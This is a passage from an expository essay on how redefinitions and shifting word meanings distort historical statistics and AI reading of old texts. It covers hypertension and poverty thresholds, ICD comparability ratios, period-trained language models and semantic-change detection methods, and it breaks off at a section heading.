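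Some historians of medicine object to the whole practice. Old records seldom contain the observations that a modern diagnosis depends on, and a modern label can hide what the illness meant to the people who described it. The first objection also applies to an AI, since no method of weighting the records can recover a symptom that nobody wrote down.

Statisticians have a better method when the change is recent. The *International Classification of Diseases*, or ICD, contains categories and rules that health authorities use to assign a cause to each death. A new edition can change the number of deaths from a disease without any change in how many people it kills. To measure the effect, statisticians code the same death certificates under both editions and calculate a *comparability ratio* for each cause:

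comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new edition / deaths assigned to it under the old edition.

The United States moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, and its National Center for Health Statistics coded a large set of deaths from 1996 under both editions. The number of deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia under the tenth edition was about 0.698 times the number under the ninth. The tenth edition's rules more often assign the death to an underlying illness that led to the pneumonia.

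Officially recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell by 31%, from about 91,900 in 1998 to about 63,700 in 1999. Under the tenth edition's rules, the 1998 figure would have been about 64,100 (91,900 × 0.698). The comparable fall is less than 1%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the new rules.

A ratio of this kind converts a total but does not identify which of the 1998 deaths would have moved to another category. It may also be wrong for a group whose ages or illnesses differ from those of the people who died in 1996. The method requires records detailed enough for both classifications. A death certificate that lists several conditions may be detailed enough, but a parish register that lists only "dropsy" is not, and experts cannot recover the missing detail from it.

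Double-coding can work for texts too, if experts label a random sample by hand. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, recommend this for historical sources that a computer model has labelled. Researchers then subtract the model's average error in the sample from the average of its labels over the whole collection.

To demonstrate the method, Johansen and colleagues took the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920 and had a simple model guess each person's gender from their name. It mistook about a third of the women for men. On the model's guesses, women's typical income was about 49% of men's, whereas the true figure was about 44%. After a correction based on 326 randomly chosen people whose gender was known, the estimate was again about 44%. (They give the gaps on a logarithmic scale, which the percentages here convert.)

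The same correction could help with "gene". Suppose a model labels 60% of a collection of papers as using the molecular sense, and experts who read a random sample find that it overstates the share by 8 percentage points. The corrected share is 52%, which could serve as a starting weight in the formula. Like a comparability ratio, this share describes the whole collection and doesn't show which sense a particular paper uses.

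### Do language models read old words in their old senses?

Experts can label a few hundred passages, but a system trained on millions of texts would have to assign most of the weights itself. Language models are the obvious tool for this, though there is evidence that they apply present-day assumptions to old texts.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told the model the date and gave it one or twenty examples of period prose. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, most often dated the continuations to the twenty-first century.

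Extra training on about 200 period passages helped a smaller version of GPT-4o imitate period writing. Experts trying to pick the genuine passage out of four chose the model's version 30% of the time and the real one 56% of the time. The passages included topics that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus and doctors now attribute to a vitamin deficiency.

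This was a test of writing, and a model that writes poor period prose might still understand it. Evidence about reading is more mixed. Johansen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label emotions in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books and compared its labels with their own. The model's accuracy was 94%, but accuracy can be high because most paragraphs do not express a given emotion. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 out of 1, and only 0.60 for irony. The researchers concede that they cannot prove their labels were better, although they examined two paragraphs closely and found that the model had missed context and misread rhetorical devices.

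*HALTT* (2026), a study of how hateful terms change over time, reports an error closer to the Pluto problem. Citing earlier work, it notes that language models tend to classify words that are offensive only today as having always been offensive, and so overlook older neutral senses. Partly for this reason and partly because of the computation required, the researchers did not let a model judge each word's history on its own. They used narrower prompts and checked the results by hand. *The dynamics of meaning through time* (2025) tested whether models could follow a century of changes in word meaning and found large differences between models.

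Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions for *Chronologic*, based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897, and asks for an answer that fits it. The table shows results for four models that answered in their own words.

| Model | Knowledge and inference (%) | Writing in a given context (%) | Average error in apparent date (years) |
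|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.0 | 26.0 | 79.1 |
| Talkie-1930, conversational version | 22.6 | 32.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 | 4.0 |

Genuine period texts average about 90 on the scale for writing, well above even the best models. Underwood and colleagues found that models still exaggerate what now seems old-fashioned, for instance by making female characters too pious. The content scores also depend on another language model, which acted as judge.

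One experiment in *Chronologic* suggests that dates and other context guide a model's reading. When researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points. Scientist AI would store similar information with every communication act, so it would at least have the clues it needed.

### Models trained only on old texts

Another way to avoid present-day assumptions is to train a model only on older texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie-1930 as one of the largest such models, with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English texts published before 1930.

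Talkie does poorly when it has to answer freely, as the table shows, but Underwood and colleagues also measured whether models assigned higher probability to the genuine answers than to wrong ones. On questions that ask for missing text, Talkie's basic version gave the genuine answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a version of the same size trained on web text. Some modern models did worse than random guessing because they gave modern-sounding wrong answers a higher probability than the genuine old ones.

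This second test is closer to what Scientist AI would need. A chatbot can reason at length and produce one suitable answer, but Scientist AI is designed to give a calibrated probability. Underwood and colleagues point out that a model's success at writing does not show that it can take a passage and return such a probability.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) found a similar pattern in Polish. Models trained on pre-1918 texts assigned higher probabilities to period vocabulary and lower probabilities to later vocabulary than comparable modern models did, although the comparison used only fourteen terms.

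Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from English texts dated 1700 to 1913 and tested how well models handle older wording. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, correctly answered 66% of a set of questions about everyday activities. When the researchers had some of the questions rewritten in an older style, it scored 54% on those, while TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%. TypewriterLM still scored well below Qwen3-4B, so training only on old texts improved its fit to the older language but left it with much weaker general ability.

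Keeping later texts out of the training data proved difficult. TypewriterLM could output that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after its training data should have ended. Luo and colleagues traced the likely source to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, whose library record gave the year the series began, 1882, rather than the year of that volume. An early version of the model could also produce information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that started in 1789. Such leaks were rare, but a system that used the same dates to choose between senses would choose the wrong senses for those volumes.

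A cutoff also doesn't separate the different senses a word had before that date. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM for the meanings of nine words whose use changed during the Industrial Revolution. It described a "train" as a set of cars drawn by a locomotive, but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and it defined "matches" as the act of matching, without mentioning the kind used to light fires. Luo and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration and note that a different prompt might bring out other senses. In these answers, though, the model generally gave one sense without mentioning another, sometimes the earlier one and sometimes the later.

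## Redrawn thresholds in medicine and statistics

Many medical and statistical terms depend on a cut-off. A person or household belongs to the category if a measured quantity is above or below a set number. When a committee moves that number, millions of people can enter or leave the category although nothing about them has changed. Old records are easiest to convert when they contain the measurement and only the cut-off has changed.

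### Lowering the cut-off for blood pressure

Doctors give blood pressure as two numbers, in millimetres of mercury. The *systolic* pressure is the peak as the heart contracts, and the *diastolic* pressure is the low point between beats. Suppose that systolic pressure in a population follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 18. A cut-off of 140 is (140 − 125)/18 ≈ 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, and about 20% of people exceed it. A cut-off of 130 is only 0.28 standard deviations above the mean, and about 39% exceed it. Lowering the cut-off by 10 nearly doubles the number of people classed as having high blood pressure, because so many people have readings close to the mean.

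The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association made a similar change in November 2017, when their guideline lowered the cut-off for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. A person has hypertension if either number reaches its cut-off. In a national survey from 2011 to 2014, 31.9% of US adults had hypertension under the old definition and 45.6% under the new one. The proportional rise is smaller than in the invented example partly because both figures include everyone who takes medication for high blood pressure.

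The guideline had much less effect on treatment. It recommended medication for 36.2% of adults, compared with 34.3% under the earlier guideline. It advised about two thirds of the people newly classified as having hypertension to change their habits instead of taking drugs.

The size of the effect depends on how many people have readings between the two cut-offs. In Korea, according to *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the same change raises the share of adults with hypertension from 30.4% to 49.2%, an extra 5.6 million people.

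### Separating a new definition from a change in health

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) publishes the official US figures on hypertension. Its *Hypertension Prevalence and Control Among Adults* put the share of adults with hypertension at 29.0% in 2015–2016. *Hypertension Prevalence Among Adults Aged 18 and Over* (Ostchega, Fryar and colleagues, 2020) put it at 45.4% in 2017–2018. Someone who compared only these figures would see a rise of 16.4 percentage points.

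Ostchega and colleagues used the new definition, but they also reported that prevalence in 2017–2018 would have been 30.7% under the old one. This makes it possible to split the rise in two. Let *p*<sub>old</sub> and *p*<sub>new</sub> be the prevalence under each definition, and let 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later surveys. Then

*p*<sub>new</sub>(2) − *p*<sub>old</sub>(1) = [*p*<sub>old</sub>(2) − *p*<sub>old</sub>(1)] + [*p*<sub>new</sub>(2) − *p*<sub>old</sub>(2)].

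The first bracket is the change in people's health under a fixed definition, and the second is the effect of the new definition on fixed data. Here they equal 30.7 − 29.0 = 1.7 points and 45.4 − 30.7 = 14.7 points. The new definition accounts for about 90% of the rise, and the rest is small enough to be sampling error.

It would be equally valid to hold the new definition fixed and measure the effect of redefinition on the earlier survey. Over these two years, that gives almost the same split, 1.8 and 14.6 points. Over longer periods, the choice can change the split substantially, as the age-adjusted figures show. The right-hand column comes from the data tables that NCHS published with the later report.

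| Survey period | Prevalence at 140/90 (%) | Prevalence at 130/80 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 28.4 | 47.0 |
| 2013–2014 | 29.3 | 41.7 |
| 2015–2016 | 29.0 | 43.6 |
| 2017–2018 | 30.7 | 45.4 |

Between 1999–2000 and 2013–2014, prevalence hardly changed under the old definition but fell by 5.3 points under the new one. The columns differ by the share of adults who took no medication and had readings between the two cut-offs, and that share fell from 18.6% to 12.4%. So whether hypertension became less common in those years depends on the cut-off.

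This also limits the usefulness of a single conversion factor, such as the comparability ratio for causes of death. The new figure is 1.65 times the old one in 1999–2000 but only 1.42 times in 2013–2014.

### How both groups can improve when nobody does

Moving a cut-off changes the average on each side of it. Suppose six people have systolic pressures of 110, 120, 130, 142, 150 and 158. With the cut-off at 140, the three below it average 120 and the three above it average 150. If the cut-off drops to 130, the person at 130 joins the upper group, so the lower group averages 115 and the upper group 145. Both averages have improved, but nobody's blood pressure has changed, and the average for all six is still 135.

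This happens whenever the people who move are worse off than the average of the group they leave and better off than the average of the group they join. People between an old and a new cut-off always meet both conditions.

Alvan Feinstein and colleagues described the effect in cancer statistics in 1985 and called it the Will Rogers phenomenon. The comedian supposedly joked that when people left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. Feinstein's group compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients from 1953 to 1964 and found better survival in every stage of the disease. But newer scans could detect small tumours that had spread, so doctors in 1977 assigned some patients to a later stage than earlier doctors would have. Those patients were sicker than most in the early stage and healthier than most in the late one. When the researchers grouped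 patients by symptoms, which the scans didn't affect, survival was about the same in both periods.

Even if every survival figure is correct, a system that learned from the two sets of hospital records could wrongly conclude that treatment had improved. Comparing survival with all stages combined removes the effect of moving patients between stages, although the two groups of patients may still differ in other ways.

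### A higher poverty line and better data

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, in *international dollars*, which adjust for price differences between countries. Its estimate of how many people were extremely poor in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) attributes the revision to new price data, a new line and new household surveys, especially in India.

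Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) lets readers separate the effect of the new poverty line from the effect of the new data for 2024. US prices rose by about 11% between 2017 and 2021, the years on which the old and new dollar figures are based. A line that only kept up with inflation would have risen to about $2.38. The rest of the increase, to $3.00, raises what a person must be able to buy to escape extreme poverty by about a quarter.

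With the line at $2.38, the new, better data would have lowered the 2024 estimate from about 692 million people to about 540 million. Raising the line to $3.00 then added about 277 million, for a total of 817 million. The published figure rose even though the new data showed the world's poorest to be better off than the World Bank had thought.

The relative size of the two effects varied by region. In World Bank (2025), the estimate of extreme poverty for 2022 fell from 9.7% to 7.3% in South Asia, largely because the new Indian survey recorded more consumption. The estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa rose from 37.0% to 45.5%.

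The World Bank's poverty line depends on how countries measure poverty. The Bank takes the median of the national poverty lines in low-income countries and rounds it. In 2025 the median was Burkina Faso's line, at $3.04. Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues explain in *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* that many countries had introduced surveys that capture more of what households consume. Measured consumption rose, and governments raised their poverty lines to match. Similarly, a clinic whose new thermometers read half a degree higher would raise its cut-off for fever.

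The adjustment makes sense for a country with a new survey, but the international line applies everywhere. Pakistan's estimates used the same 2018/19 survey before and after the update. ProPakistani (2025) reported that the World Bank's country director attributed the new figures to updated thresholds and better data from other countries, not to worse living standards.

### When the old and new figures cannot be compared directly

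The split for hypertension was possible because NCHS could apply both definitions to the same blood pressure readings. When a survey question is reworded, there may be no such shared data for comparing the two versions.

The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A shop that used AI only for advertising or accounts could now say yes. The Economic Innovation Group puts the share of firms reporting AI use at 10% in September 2025, under the old wording, and 17.3% in November, under the new one.

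The reported share of American firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points, or nearly three quarters, in two months, but most of that increase probably came from the new wording of the question. Under the old wording, the share had risen from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 by about 0.27 points a month. At that rate, two months would add about half a point, which leaves nearly 7 points to the new wording. This is only an estimate, since use might have been growing faster by then. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, which also suggests that the jump came from the question.

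"How widely do American firms use AI?" has more than one answer, even when the wording stays the same. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more.

The redefinition of obesity goes further by changing what doctors have to measure. The usual definition is a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, where BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. *Defining disease or delaying care* (2026) points out that BMI does not distinguish fat from muscle or show where fat is stored. BMI therefore overestimates the risk for muscular people and underestimates it for some people with fat around their internal organs.

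In January 2025 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed a replacement in *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025), which defines *clinical obesity* as an illness in which excess body fat impairs organs or tissues. Commission member Baur (2025) explains in *The Lancet Commission on clinical obesity* that doctors should confirm the excess fat by measuring it directly or by using another body measurement, such as waist size. People with excess fat whose organs work normally have "preclinical obesity".

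A muscular athlete, a person with excess fat who is in good health, and a person whose excess fat makes it hard to breathe could all have a BMI of 31. All three are obese by BMI, but only the third has clinical obesity. A survey that recorded only height and weight cannot distinguish them, so it cannot provide the second half of the decomposition.

According to The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology's *Global Commission proposes major overhaul of obesity diagnosis*, 75 medical organisations endorsed the commission's report. Obesity statistics still generally rely on BMI, however, so for most purposes the commission's reformed definition has not yet become the current one.

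### The threshold for statistical significance

Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if its *p*-value is below 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. In 2017 Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the threshold to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. A new finding with a *p*-value of 0.02 would then be called "suggestive" instead of significant.

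Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and detect every real effect. At a significance threshold of 0.05, they will also get about 50 false positives from the 1,000 false hypotheses, so a third of their significant results will be wrong. At 0.005, they will get about 5, or less than 5% of their significant results. But a study at 0.005 needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

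Daniël Lakens and 87 colleagues replied that no single threshold suits every study, because false positives and missed effects do more harm in some studies than in others. They wanted researchers to choose a threshold in advance, justify it, and stop using the label "statistically significant". Blakeley McShane and colleagues objected to thresholds altogether and wanted researchers to weigh the *p*-value alongside other evidence, such as the quality of the data and the plausibility of the effect.

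The threshold of 0.05 remains common, but some fields had stricter ones long before the proposal. Particle physicists normally require a *p*-value of about 0.0000003 before they announce a discovery. A reader therefore cannot tell from a paper's date alone what "significant" means in it. Readers can apply any threshold if the paper gives its *p*-values, but if it only reports that an effect was significant, a reader who prefers 0.005 cannot tell whether the effect meets that threshold.

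### Did the meaning change, or only the test?

When a threshold moves, the word may have a new meaning, or there may be a better test for the old one. In 1971 John Grimley Evans and Geoffrey Rose proposed defining hypertension as the level of blood pressure above which investigation and treatment do more good than harm. If that is the word's intension, the 2017 guideline kept it and gave a better estimate of the level. In that case, the old prevalence estimate of 32% was wrong, like the old figure for Mercury's rotation. But if "hypertension" meant a pressure of at least 140/90, the guideline changed the intension, and the old prevalence estimate is still true in the original sense.

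There is evidence for each view. A large American trial published in 2015 found that aiming for a systolic pressure below 120 instead of 140 reduced deaths among people at high risk of heart disease. This discovery about the benefits of treatment influenced the new guideline. But European cardiologists, who knew about the same trial, kept the definition at 140/90 in 2018 and again in 2024. Risk rises gradually with blood pressure, without a gap like the one Soter found between planets and smaller bodies, so the evidence leaves room for a decision about where to draw the line.

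The condition and the test for it are easier to tell apart in the case of extreme poverty. The United Nations goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030 describes it as "currently measured" by an income of less than $1.25 a day, which allows for a different measure later. The World Bank maintains that its line still identifies people who are poor by the standards of the poorest countries. Our World in Data says the 2025 revision shifted the goalposts. Both are right, because the World Bank kept its method of setting the line, but people now need more purchasing power to be above it.

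When a question names no threshold, an AI could check whether its answer changes across the thresholds in use and, if it does not, give that answer without choosing one. For example, the answer to "Has extreme poverty fallen since 1990?" is yes under both the old and new World Bank poverty lines. The old estimates show 1.3 billion people escaping extreme poverty by 2022, and the new ones show 1.5 billion.

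Other questions do depend on the threshold. Someone with a blood pressure of 134/84 who takes no medication has hypertension under the American definition but not the European one. Stating the threshold makes clear which definition is meant, but the system still has to choose one if the user wants a plain yes or no. As with "planet", a date does not identify the threshold, because the World Bank has published two figures for extreme poverty in 2022, and Ostchega and colleagues gave two for hypertension in 2017–2018.

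When the original measurements are available, a system can answer for several thresholds at once. The World Bank's data platform, for example, lets users set their own poverty line. But written records often contain only the label. A doctor's note from 2014 that a patient did not have hypertension suggests that the patient's blood pressure was below 140/90, but it may still have been 130/80 or higher.

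## Detecting changes of meaning from text

Most changes of meaning happen without a resolution or guideline to record them. For example, "broadcast" once meant scattering seed, and around 1920 it began to mean sending out radio signals. A system trained on old and new texts would have to detect such a change from the texts themselves. Computational linguists have developed methods that do this by comparing the words that appear around a given word in different periods.

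### Turning words into numbers

The methods assume that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word by the words that appear near it. The simplest kind counts how often every other word appears within a few words of the one it represents. Programs such as word2vec produce a shorter list, often of a few hundred numbers, by learning to predict which words appear near one another. If we read the numbers as coordinates, the embeddings of words with similar contexts point in similar directions.

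The usual measure of how far two lists *x* and *y* differ is their *cosine distance*:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖).

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

To measure change, researchers train one set of embeddings on the texts of each period and compare a word's two lists. But training does not fix the direction of the axes, so one whole set may come out turned relative to the other. Distances within each set stay the same, while distances between the sets become meaningless. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, solved this by turning the earlier set until it lay as close as possible to the later one:

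*R* = arg min<sub>*Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*</sub> ‖*QW*<sup>(*t*)</sup> − *W*<sup>(*t*+1)</sup>‖<sub>F</sub>.

*W*<sup>(*t*)</sup> is a table with one column of numbers for each word in period *t*. *Q* can be any rotation or reflection, since these don't change the distances between words within a period. The double bars with the subscript F mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

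Here is an invented example in two dimensions. "Plane" used to appear mostly in writing about geometry and now appears mostly in writing about aircraft, while "horizontal" and "pilot" still appear in the same contexts as before. Suppose thousands of other words do too, so the best rotation is a quarter turn anticlockwise.

| Word | Earlier set | Earlier set, rotated | Later set | Distance before rotation | Distance after rotation |
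|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horizontal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| pilot | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| plane | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 1.84 | 0.46 |

Before the rotation, all three words seem to have changed. Afterwards only "plane" has, and it has moved from near "horizontal" to near "pilot".

### Two proposed laws of change

Hamilton and colleagues applied the method to large collections of English, French, German and Chinese texts, most of which go back to the early nineteenth century. They first checked it against 28 known shifts. "Broadcast", for example, should move towards "radio" and away from "seed". With word2vec and the largest English collection, every shift went in the right direction, and 89% were statistically significant. In a much smaller collection, 88% went in the right direction and only 50% were significant.

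They also listed, for each method, the ten words in English fiction that had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of word2vec's ten to be real changes of meaning, including "wanting", which shifted from "lacking" to "wishing". Word2vec's list also included "romance", because some of the scanned books had advertisements on their covers. Another method's list included "male", whose meaning had not changed, although writers had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality.

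From the same kind of data, Hamilton and colleagues proposed two laws. The *law of conformity* holds that common words change more slowly than rare ones. The *law of innovation* holds that, among equally common words, those with more senses change faster. Together they give

rate of change ∝ *f*<sup> *a*</sup> × *s*<sup> *b*</sup>,

where *f* is the word's frequency and *s* is a score for how varied its contexts are, which stands in for its number of senses. The estimates of *a* ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 across the collections, and those of *b* from 0.08 to 0.53. If *a* were −0.5, a word a hundred times as common as another would change a tenth as fast. Laws like these would be useful to a system that has to guess which words in an old text have drifted.

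Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested the laws on texts in which no change was possible. They took five-word snippets of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 and shuffled them, so that every "decade" contained snippets from the whole century. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the genuine decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

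A small difference between the genuine and shuffled texts remained in a statistical model that also allowed for repeated measurements of the same word. Frequency accounted for 67% of the variation in the genuine texts and 56% in the shuffled ones. Adding the number of senses raised these figures to 68% and 60%. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the effects may be real but are far smaller than the original study had claimed.

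The explanation is sampling noise. Two samples of text never contain exactly the same contexts for a word, so its two lists differ even if nothing has changed. For two independent samples, with each list scaled to length 1, Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that

average of *d*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Var(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

so the expected distance equals the total variance of the numbers in the list. Suppose a common word's list lands 10 degrees to one side or the other of its true direction, with equal probability. Two samples then coincide half the time and are 20 degrees apart the other half, for an average distance of 0.03. If a rare word's list lands 30 degrees to either side, the average is 0.25. The rare word appears to change eight times as much, although neither has changed at all.

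Hamilton and colleagues used word2vec for the laws partly because they knew that another of their methods was vulnerable to this noise, but Dubossarsky's group got similar results with word2vec on samples from a single year. *Word Embeddings* (2020) replied that averaging over several aligned samples reduces the noise, and that genuine and shuffled texts then give clearly different results for frequency. *Words are Malleable* (2017) found the frequency pattern between Labour and Conservative speeches from the Thatcher years as well, so it isn't specific to change over time, but the law about senses did not hold strongly there. Noise would produce such a pattern between any two bodies of text, though the parties may also really have differed more over rare words. A survey, *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), described the laws as an open question.

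For a system that reads old texts, the shuffled-date control matters more than the laws of semantic change. A distance of 0.25 is evidence of change only if shuffling the texts' dates gives a much smaller distance for the same word.

### Comparing individual uses

Newer language models, which compute a separate list for each occurrence of a word, can keep its senses apart, but researchers then have to compare two whole collections of lists. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, describe the standard ways of doing so. *Average pairwise distance* compares every earlier use with every later one. If *A* is the set of earlier uses and *B* the set of later ones,

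APD(*A*, *B*) = (1 / |*A*||*B*|) Σ<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> Σ<sub>*b*∈*B*</sub> *d*(*a*, *b*).

Average pairwise distance can be higher for a word that has not changed than for one that has. Suppose uses in the same sense have a distance of 0 and uses in different senses a distance of 1. A word with two senses, each making up half its uses in both periods, has not changed, but its average distance is 0.5. A word that had one sense and has gained another, which makes up 10% of its later uses, has an average distance of only 0.1.

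Goworek and Dubossarsky instead propose matching each use with the nearest use from the other period and averaging those distances. This gives 0 for the unchanged word and 0.05 for the one with a new sense. If later uses lack a close match among the earlier ones, a word has probably gained a sense, and if earlier uses lack a close match among the later ones, it has probably lost one.

Another approach groups a word's occurrences into clusters, treats each cluster as a sense and tracks its share of the uses over time. This comes closest to what a question-answering system needs, because it assigns a sense to each occurrence. But Zichert and Simons point out that researchers have to choose the clustering method and the number of senses, and that the resulting lists of senses do not determine which ones are historically meaningful. For example, a method told to find five clusters in papers about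 genes will find five, regardless of how many senses the word has.

### SemEval-2020 and its faults

The best-known common test of methods for detecting changes of meaning is Task 1 of SemEval-2020, a language-processing competition. The task attracted 33 teams. The organisers chose 37 English words, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish, and supplied texts from two periods for each language. The English texts came from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. The two subtasks were to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense and to rank the words by how much their meaning had changed.

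The correct answers came from human readers. The organisers showed them pairs of sentences containing the same word and asked how closely related its two uses were. A computer program then grouped the uses into senses using these judgements, and the organisers compared the senses found in each period.

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) criticise both this procedure and the data. Meanings often change gradually, but the test counts separate senses, and the result depends on how the program divides them. The readers agreed only moderately, with scores of about 0.52 for English, 0.58 for Swedish and 0.60 for German, where 1 is perfect agreement. Latin readers were so scarce that only one person judged each word. The official answers list the German word *Seminar* as unchanged, but Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from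 a university department to a course.

Errors in the texts made the test even less reliable. The English data wrongly include "landing" in "They sail round an Island without landing" as a use of the noun "land". Phan-Tat and colleagues counted 212 errors from automatic scanning in 100 lines of the older Swedish texts, and none in the older Latin texts. Such errors can make a word's contexts seem to change when only the scan quality differs.

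The word lists are also short. With 37 English words, one more correct answer raises a team's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and the margin of error can reach 16 points either way. The kind of noise that Dubossarsky's group described was also a problem here. The organisers had tried to keep word frequency from predicting the answers, but some teams' predictions of change still had a correlation above 0.8 with measures of frequency.

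### The best scores and the rivals that show their evidence

Researchers score the ranking subtask with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The best English entry in 2020 scored 0.436. XL-LEXEME, a model released in 2023, scored 0.757. Its developers trained it to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, which is close to what the human readers did. That score is based on only 37 words, and the method Phan-Tat and colleagues use for margins of error gives it a range of about 0.57 to 0.87.

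Models of this kind are hard to check because a distance between two lists of numbers does not show which uses changed. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is easier to inspect. It counts the words that stand in each grammatical relation to the target word, such as the adjectives that modify it, and measures how much those counts differ between periods. For "plane", "horizontal" and "vertical" became less common and "military" became more common, so a historian can see the evidence for the change directly. The table compares the method's best results with those of XL-LEXEME and a simple method based on word counts.

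| Method | English | German | Latin | Swedish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.022 | 0.216 | 0.359 | −0.022 | 0.144 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.277 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.162 | 0.239 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.757 | 0.877 | −0.056 | 0.754 | 0.583 |

XL-LEXEME far outperforms other methods in three languages but does no better than chance in Latin, where plain word counts do best. A high average score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will work well on a language or period nobody has tested it on.

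A related method does slightly better in English, scoring 0.306. In *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026), Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues used a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as selling or departing. "Plane" came to appear more often in sentences about selling and departing, and less often in sentences about parts and wholes. The researchers could test the method only in English because they found no reliable labelling program for the other languages.

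The choice of measure also affects the results. Across seven languages, XL-LEXEME averaged 0.635 with average pairwise distance. Goworek and Dubossarsky raised this to 0.694 by simplifying the lists of numbers and pairing earlier and later uses one to one.

Another approach is to ask a chatbot whether a word has the same meaning in two passages. Zichert and Simons report a 2025 study in which ChatGPT showed promise at this task but was less accurate than specialised models, especially for small changes over short periods. Newer chatbots may do better, since they have become much better at answering questions about old texts.

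*HALTT* hid each word from a language model and showed it only the word's dictionary definitions, to make the model less likely to apply present-day meanings to old words. The model then had to say whether at least one definition was offensive and at least one was not. This cut a list of 2,503 candidates to 522. When *HALTT* also supplied examples and quotations, the model kept 2,427 of the 2,503.

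### "Virtual" and "Planck" in physics

Historians of science have begun to apply these methods to scientific terms. In a 2025 study described by Zichert and Simons, Zichert and colleagues examined the word "virtual" in physics texts from 1924 to 2022. Physicists call a particle virtual if it appears only in the intermediate steps of a process and no instrument registers it directly. The researchers gave a language model extra training on the physics texts, used it to compute a list of numbers for each occurrence of "virtual", and tracked both the word's main meaning and its range of senses. As a check, they used grammatical analysis to find the nouns that "virtual" most often described. Their results suggest that the concept of a virtual particle became more stable after 1950, although the term acquired a wider range of senses.

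Simons chose "Planck" for a similar study because its senses are well known. It can refer to the physicist Max Planck, a physical constant, a very small unit of length or a space telescope, among other things, so Simons could check whether the clusters matched the real senses before following them through papers on astrophysics and particle physics from 1990 to 2022. The telescope, which the European Space Agency launched in 2009, emerged as a dominant sense.

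A single average for "Planck" would have shown a large change but not its cause. The clusters show that the cause was a new telescope, and they give no evidence that "Planck's constant" now refers to a different quantity. A system that kept only the average might wrongly treat older statements about the constant as out of date.

### When usage and extension come apart

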